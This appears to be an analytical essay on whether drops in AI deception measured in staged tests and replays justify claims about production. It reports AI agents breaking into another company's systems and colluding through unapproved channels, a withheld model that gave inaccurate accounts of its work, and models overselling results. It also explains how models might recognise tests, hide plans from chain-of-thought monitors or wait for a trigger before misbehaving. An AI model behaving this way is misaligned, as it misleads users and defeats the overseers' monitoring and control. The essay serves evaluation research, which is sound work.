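The more widely reported incident that month began during a cybersecurity evaluation, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and said agents could now collaborate through unapproved channels. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists other incidents, including agents that targeted government websites.

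Earlier testing had given some warning of this kind of behaviour. OpenAI reported in the preview system card for GPT-5.6 that the new models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. But a general tendency to overreach doesn't predict how often agents will break into other organisations' systems, or whether they will work together to do it.

OpenAI later built a test in which an agent could reach a simulated message board that encouraged it to act improperly. Sol interacted with the board in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%. Astra interacted with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. Such a test might have been a useful warning before July, but OpenAI based it on what it had learned from the incident.

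Engadget gives no earlier test results for the agents involved in the other incidents. The public record of the incidents has also been incomplete. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites, and that it promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Without a full count of incidents and of the runs in which they could have occurred, nobody outside the company can calculate a rate to compare with its tests.

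### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. The model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Helsinki Times' *OpenAI cancels new model release over safety concerns* adds that it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in tests of whether it followed people's instructions and intended goals.

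The tests of GPT-6 Astra, published less than four weeks earlier, had shown the opposite trend. Astra deceived less than Sol in staged coding tasks and received fewer flags in replayed ones. The tests were not designed to predict whether the next version would be worse, and their results gave no sign that it would be. A reduction measured in one model has to be measured again in its successor, even when the version number makes the update look small.

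The press accounts give no deception rates for GPT-6.1 Astra and don't specify whether the result came from staged tests, replays or both. OpenAI withheld the model, so no production traffic exists to show whether users would have seen the same increase. GPT-5.2 did worse than its predecessor on several staged tests but deceived real users less often, so a bad test result doesn't establish that a model would deceive users more often in production.

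The new model may also have had more opportunities to misreport its work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. An agent that works through more obstacles takes more actions and has more to report, so the share of tasks with a false statement could rise even if the rate per action stayed the same. Publishing both rates would help to distinguish a greater tendency to misreport from more opportunities to do so.

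OpenAI plans to look for the cause and to continue training the same underlying model, rewarding correct behaviour. If it trains on situations close to those in the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, its next model may improve greatly on those tests but much less in ordinary work, as o3 and o4-mini did after anti-scheming training. Replayed tasks left out of training would better predict how the model will behave for users.

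## What can a developer justifiably conclude from a simulated reduction?

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after its deception results got worse. More often, a developer's results have improved, and it wants to tell customers that the new model will deceive them less. Better results are direct evidence only of how the model behaves in the tests, and they support a claim about users only if four other things are true.

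The tests must measure the behaviour the developer wants to reduce. The model must not behave well only because it is in a test. The tested situations must account for much of the deception users meet, or at least resemble the situations that do. The monitor must detect deception about as well in the new model as in the old one.

OpenAI's results give reasons to doubt each of these. GPT-5.2's guesses about missing images may have come partly from following a formatting rule. Anti-scheming training made models more aware of being tested, and it reduced covert actions far more than deception in realistic conversations. A monitor has less to read in Astra's reasoning than it had in Sol's.

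A developer can be fairly confident in each premise and still have weak support for the conclusion. For example, a developer who is 80% sure of each of the four premises, and treats them as independent, should be only 41% sure that they all hold (0.8⁴). If one fails, deception may still have fallen in production, but the test result is no longer a good reason to think so. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should state and justify assumptions like these whenever they base a safety plan on evaluations.

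More staged tests can strengthen some of the premises. For example, scenarios from new fields of work would cover more of what users do. But more tests can't establish that the model behaves the same way outside them, because a model that behaves well only in tests would pass the new ones too. *When can we trust model evaluations?* makes this point about any evaluation that only observes a model's behaviour. To trust the result, a developer needs a separate reason to believe the model isn't gaming the evaluation.

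### Improvement and concealment

OpenAI illustrates the problem with a stock trader who breaks the law and hides the evidence. The trader makes more money than an honest colleague and looks just as law-abiding to an observer. Training against scheming could likewise produce either an honest model or one that schemes more carefully, and the visible deception would disappear in both cases.

Apollo Research concludes that it matters why a model's behaviour changed, not only that it did. It wants anti-scheming training to work far outside the situations used in training, whether or not the model recognises a test, and even on a model that already has misaligned goals. In a talk on the 2025 study, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Hobbhahn says the work covers the easy case. Nobody told or trained the models to resist the anti-scheming training, so the thirtyfold reduction doesn't show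 how well the training would work on a model that tried to resist it.

Realistic conversations can expose a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, but not one that deceives in both tests and real use in ways the monitor misses. The second form of concealment needs a different check.

OpenAI read the models' chains of thought to learn why they acted as they did. The models quoted the anti-scheming rules in their reasoning, which is some evidence of honesty. But training had taught them to reason about those rules, so a quotation is weaker evidence of motive than it would be from a model that had never seen them. OpenAI adds that reading chains of thought for motives works only if training puts no pressure on what a model writes in them.

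Even counting deception in production could mislead a developer. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI describe the possibility that a model behaves well only where it believes someone is monitoring it. If a customer had strict limits on data retention, for instance, the model might infer that nobody would read the logs. The developer could then find little deception in the traffic it examines while more occurs in the rest.

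Manual review found little reasoning of this general kind, called metagaming, in current use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal Codex conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT answers, and none of the confirmed cases showed awareness of the deployment environment. These figures cover only reasoning that the models wrote down.

### How far a result should change a developer's mind

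On reading Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's shortform*, kept wondering whether a deceptive model would have produced the same observations. Bayes' rule turns this question into arithmetic:

odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result if the improvement is general ÷ probability if it exists only in tests)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer thinks an improvement is equally likely to be general or limited to tests. The developer then sees deception fall in a staged test. The probability of seeing this is 0.9 if the improvement is general and 0.8 if it is limited to tests, because training on similar scenarios would probably lower the score either way. The result therefore raises the probability of a general improvement from 50% to 53% (odds of 0.9 to 0.8).

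The developer next replays real conversations with the old and new models. If the improvement is general, the probability that the new model shows less deception in these replays is 0.7. It is not higher because the improvement might be too small to detect or might concern situations that users rarely create. If the improvement exists only in tests, the probability is 0.1, because the replayed conversations contain few of the features that mark a staged test.

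| Result | Probability if general | Probability if test-only | Ratio | Belief in a general improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 50% |
| Fall in the staged test | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 53% |
| Then a fall in the replays | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 89% |
| Or no fall in the replays | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 27% |

The replay is much more informative because the two explanations predict different results for it. The developer would need 17 more staged tests like the first to reach the same confidence, even if each counted as independent evidence. In practice the tests wouldn't be independent, because a model that had learned to behave well in one staged test would probably behave well in the next.

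Judging by GPT-5.4's record, a real replay may be less informative than the invented one in this example. OpenAI forecast a fall in all three kinds of deception that became less common, but also in two of the five that did not. A forecast fall was 2.5 times as likely when the real rate fell as when it did not. With a ratio of 2.5 instead of 7, the developer's belief would rise to only 74%. Eight categories from one release are too few to estimate the ratio reliably, and comparing replays of both models would remove some of the bias.

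The example also leaves out the possibility that the new model deceives as much as before and hides it from the monitor. Suppose the developer starts with a 45% belief in general improvement, 45% in test-only improvement and 10% in concealment. Concealment would lower the flagged rate in both tests, so we can treat each fall as being as likely as under a general improvement, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. After the rate falls in both tests, belief in a general improvement is 74%, but belief in concealment has also risen, from 10% to 16%. Only evidence about the monitor could distinguish concealment from a general improvement.

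Developers can also try to tell the explanations apart by suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested. In forum notes on Anthropic's system cards, Pan compares Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In ordinary automated audits, about 12% of Opus 4.5's behaviour was misaligned, compared with 8% for Opus 4.6. When Anthropic used activation steering to suppress test awareness, the gap almost disappeared, with worst results of 18% for Opus 4.5 and 17.5% for Opus 4.6.

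This comparison covers misaligned behaviour in general, and in these two models steering most affected cooperation with harmful requests. Steering may also disturb a model in other ways. Still, Pan's suggestion that Anthropic compare steered models with each other is good, because a change in awareness can look like a change in behaviour when ordinary scores are compared.

A developer can learn little about rare, severe deception from these calculations. Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that training eliminated a severe kind of deception or left it in one in a million answers. If the deception is gone, a perfect monitor will find nothing in a replay of 200,000 answers, but it will also find nothing 82% of the time if the deception remains. A clean result therefore raises the probability of elimination from 50% to only 55%.

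A model that waits for a particular opportunity would be harder still to catch. *When can we trust model evaluations?* includes an example from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, of a model that waits to see the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors aren't publicly known, before misbehaving. Testers can't put the factors into a scenario because they don't have them. The model could treat everything else as a test and behave well for years in staged scenarios, replays and ordinary use.

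### Matching the claim to the evidence

A developer can avoid most overstatements by making only claims that the kind of test can support. The table lists claims that might appear in a system card, from easiest to hardest to support.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deception fell in these scenarios | The same staged tests and monitor for both models | The monitor may work less well on one model |
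| Users will meet less deception | Falls in several dissimilar staged tests and in replays of both models | Small changes are hard to predict, and users may bring new kinds of work |
| The new rate will be about 1 in 1,000 | A replay forecast, with the errors of earlier forecasts | The replay may differ from the live product |
| Deception among users fell by half | Production counts for both models, preferably from an A/B test | The sample may leave out some customers |
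| Severe deception is below a stated rate | A large random sample with few or no cases, and an estimate of what the monitor misses | Cases may cluster in a few unusual settings |
| The model never deceives severely | No available test | – |

Agreement between different kinds of evidence is a better guide to whether deception will rise or fall in production than a large change in one kind. For GPT-5.2, staged tests indicated the wrong direction, while prompts from past real conversations indicated the right one. A developer with conflicting results like these should report the conflict and wait for production data before claiming an improvement.

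The developer should publish a forecast rate as a range. OpenAI's forecasts had a median error of 1.5-fold, so for a forecast of 100 cases per 100,000 answers, a range of 67 to 150 would be too narrow to include the true rate about half the time.

OpenAI has sometimes been suitably cautious in its claims about severe cases. It described the results of GPT-5.5's replayed coding tasks as additional evidence of a low propensity for severe misalignment in internal use, but said they were less useful as a direct measure of safety for outside customers. The year before, it wrote that it had no evidence that deployed models could suddenly begin seriously harmful scheming. The value of that statement depends on how thoroughly the company had looked for such evidence.

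### Practices that make the evidence stronger

In the anti-scheming study, different researchers built the training and test environments, but OpenAI and Apollo shared both datasets with each other. Nothing suggests that anyone trained on the test data, though a stricter design would withhold that data from the people training the model until training was finished.

A test can lose its value even if none of its examples enter the training data. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a training method, none of which makes the model more honest with users. If each has an independent 10% chance of passing because of some quirk in the test, the chance that at least one passes is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn of a similar problem when developers turn misbehaviour caught in deployment into tests and then improve the model until it passes. Over time, this could favour models that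 are good at avoiding detection. A developer can limit the damage by reserving one set of tests for a single use at the end.

Replayed conversations also need to be kept out of training, which could in principle include them because OpenAI takes them from people who let it use their data to improve its models. A developer could prevent this by setting some conversations aside for testing before training begins.

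Registering a forecast before release stops a developer from adjusting it to fit the outcome. If the developer can change the forecast afterwards, a good match is likely whether or not the method works, so it is almost no evidence that the method works. Developers could also usefully register their criteria for deception along with the predicted rates. If OpenAI had written down in advance which answers would count as deceptive when a prompt demanded a number, readers would have less reason to doubt its later explanations of GPT-5.2's bad scores.

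When a developer publishes its forecast errors, readers can use them to judge its next forecast. The calculation with GPT-5.4's eight categories is possible only because OpenAI published forecasts that turned out badly. If a developer reported only its successes, every replay would look like strong evidence.

Outside researchers need access to data to check any of this. OpenAI gave Apollo limited access to the private reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but only for the length of the project. For replays, outsiders have old public conversations but no production rates. The problem extends to other measures. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI published scores, which third parties can't verify, for how well its models predict text from its internal code.

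Suppose an automated grader reads a model's chain of thought during training and lowers the reward whenever the model writes that it will bluff. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up bluffing or by leaving the plan out of its reasoning. If it leaves the plan out, a monitor that reads the reasoning will flag less deception after training, even though users receive just as many false answers.

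OpenAI's 2026 guidelines recommend withholding a model's reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A separate monitor can read the reasoning to measure deception, as long as its results aren't used in the reward. Withholding the reasoning from graders removes one cause of unreadable reasoning but doesn't guarantee that the reasoning will stay informative, so a developer also has to measure that for each new model.

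The same guidelines call for developers to track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress. This is sensible, but a threshold based only on models saying they recognise a test would miss cases where they recognise it without saying so.

### What developers and the UK institute now claim

In November 2026, Anthropic explained that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on tests someone built (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). It added that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The company recommends checking automated graders against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty and documenting the test settings so that others can repeat the work.

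Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic, in its 2026 Risk Report, said its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, which would weaken behavioural tests as evidence of alignment.

Anthropic found some direct evidence of this in Claude Opus 4.7. When researchers suppressed representations linked to testing and monitoring, the model was genuinely deceptive more often, for example by fabricating data, though the rate stayed below 2%. According to the system card, which Pan quotes, some of the model's apparent honesty "may be contingent on evaluation-like circumstances". Anthropic suspects that artificial-looking honesty training caused this. If so, the kind of environment that produces a large fall in measured deception could also teach a model to limit its honesty to settings that look like tests.

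The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar view when it tested Opus 4.7 for attempts to compromise research. It found none, but in 21.3% of runs the model mentioned that it might be in a test, and the institute thought the model could probably recognise other tests without saying so. It advised readers to interpret this result cautiously, because the model might act differently given a real opportunity.

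Less is public about how Google DeepMind interprets such results. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes automated tests and specialist teams that try to break through the safeguards of Google's Gemini models, as well as separate reports on content safety and advanced capabilities. This description of Google's testing doesn't amount to a claim that less deception in tests means less deception in production.

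OpenAI's position has moved from individual test results towards safety cases, which come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Because the argument is specific to a context, evidence from an invented logistics firm doesn't automatically support a claim about a chat assistant. Anthropic says in its own sketches of safety cases that they should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

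In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they can't easily be as rigorous for AI as in older industries, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents.

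However, the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, and The Indian Express notes that they exclude internal and external deployment. A good safety case of this kind could justify continuing to train a model in a sealed environment, but it would not show that customers will receive fewer false reports from the finished product.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, does cover deployment. OpenAI writes that during research it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends heavily on isolation and monitoring. It requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and relies more on alignment as the model gains wider access. A fall in deception is therefore one of several grounds for release. This use of the result is more defensible because misjudging a model's honesty need not lead directly to serious harm if the other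 safeguards work.

Those safeguards partly share a weakness with the tests, since both rely on monitors. InfoCom reports that by December OpenAI was saying that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. OpenAI proposed that to pass the first agreed limit on capability, a developer should mainly have to show that it can still monitor its models.

### Privacy, cost and self-grading

The best pre-release evidence comes from people's private conversations, and some users would object to a company replaying them even with their names removed. OpenAI requires users' permission, removes identifying details, and publishes only totals. This is a reasonable compromise, though it loses some accuracy. Developers could recruit volunteers from missing groups, including businesses, and let auditors run their analyses on the company's systems so that no conversations leave the company.

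Cost is a weaker objection for a large developer. OpenAI says that replaying conversations requires a one-time investment in infrastructure, and that it can then reuse the graders and sample more traffic by spending more on computing. Staged tests need new manual work for each new kind of behaviour. A new company with no users has no conversations of its own to replay. It could start with public conversations and then release the model to a small group, but it should limit its claims to the tests until it has counted deception in that group's conversations.

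Delay also costs money, and a careful developer may lose customers to a careless one. According to InfoCom, OpenAI argues that shared standards would remove this disadvantage. This supports applying the same requirements to every developer, but it doesn't make weak evidence any stronger in the meantime.

The most serious objection is that developers grade themselves. The same company often trains the model, builds the tests, runs the monitor and decides what to publish. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies usually fail to explain why their results indicate safety. That post is about tests for dangerous capabilities, but the same problem arises whenever a system card reports less deception without explaining why the result should hold in production.

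OpenAI can reply that it has cancelled a release over deception and published results that embarrassed it. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the company's safety-case guidelines also give several senior managers a veto over each training run and hold them accountable for incidents in their performance reviews. These constraints are real, but the managers, who include the head of research and the chief scientist, all work for the company that benefits if training continues.

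In its policy, Anthropic offers periodic Risk Reports but promises only to work towards comprehensive outside review of them, as Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he writes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a joint standards body by early 2027. Common definitions of deception would make the developers' results easier to compare, but a body they run would not by itself be independent of them.

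User reports are one check that developers don't control. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 overselling their work and inventing poor excuses for stopping early. The author acknowledges that his difficult tasks probably make such failures more common or more visible, so his account can't show how often they occur in general. To measure that, an outside auditor would need to draw its own random sample of production conversations, choose its own monitor and publish the count without the developer's approval.
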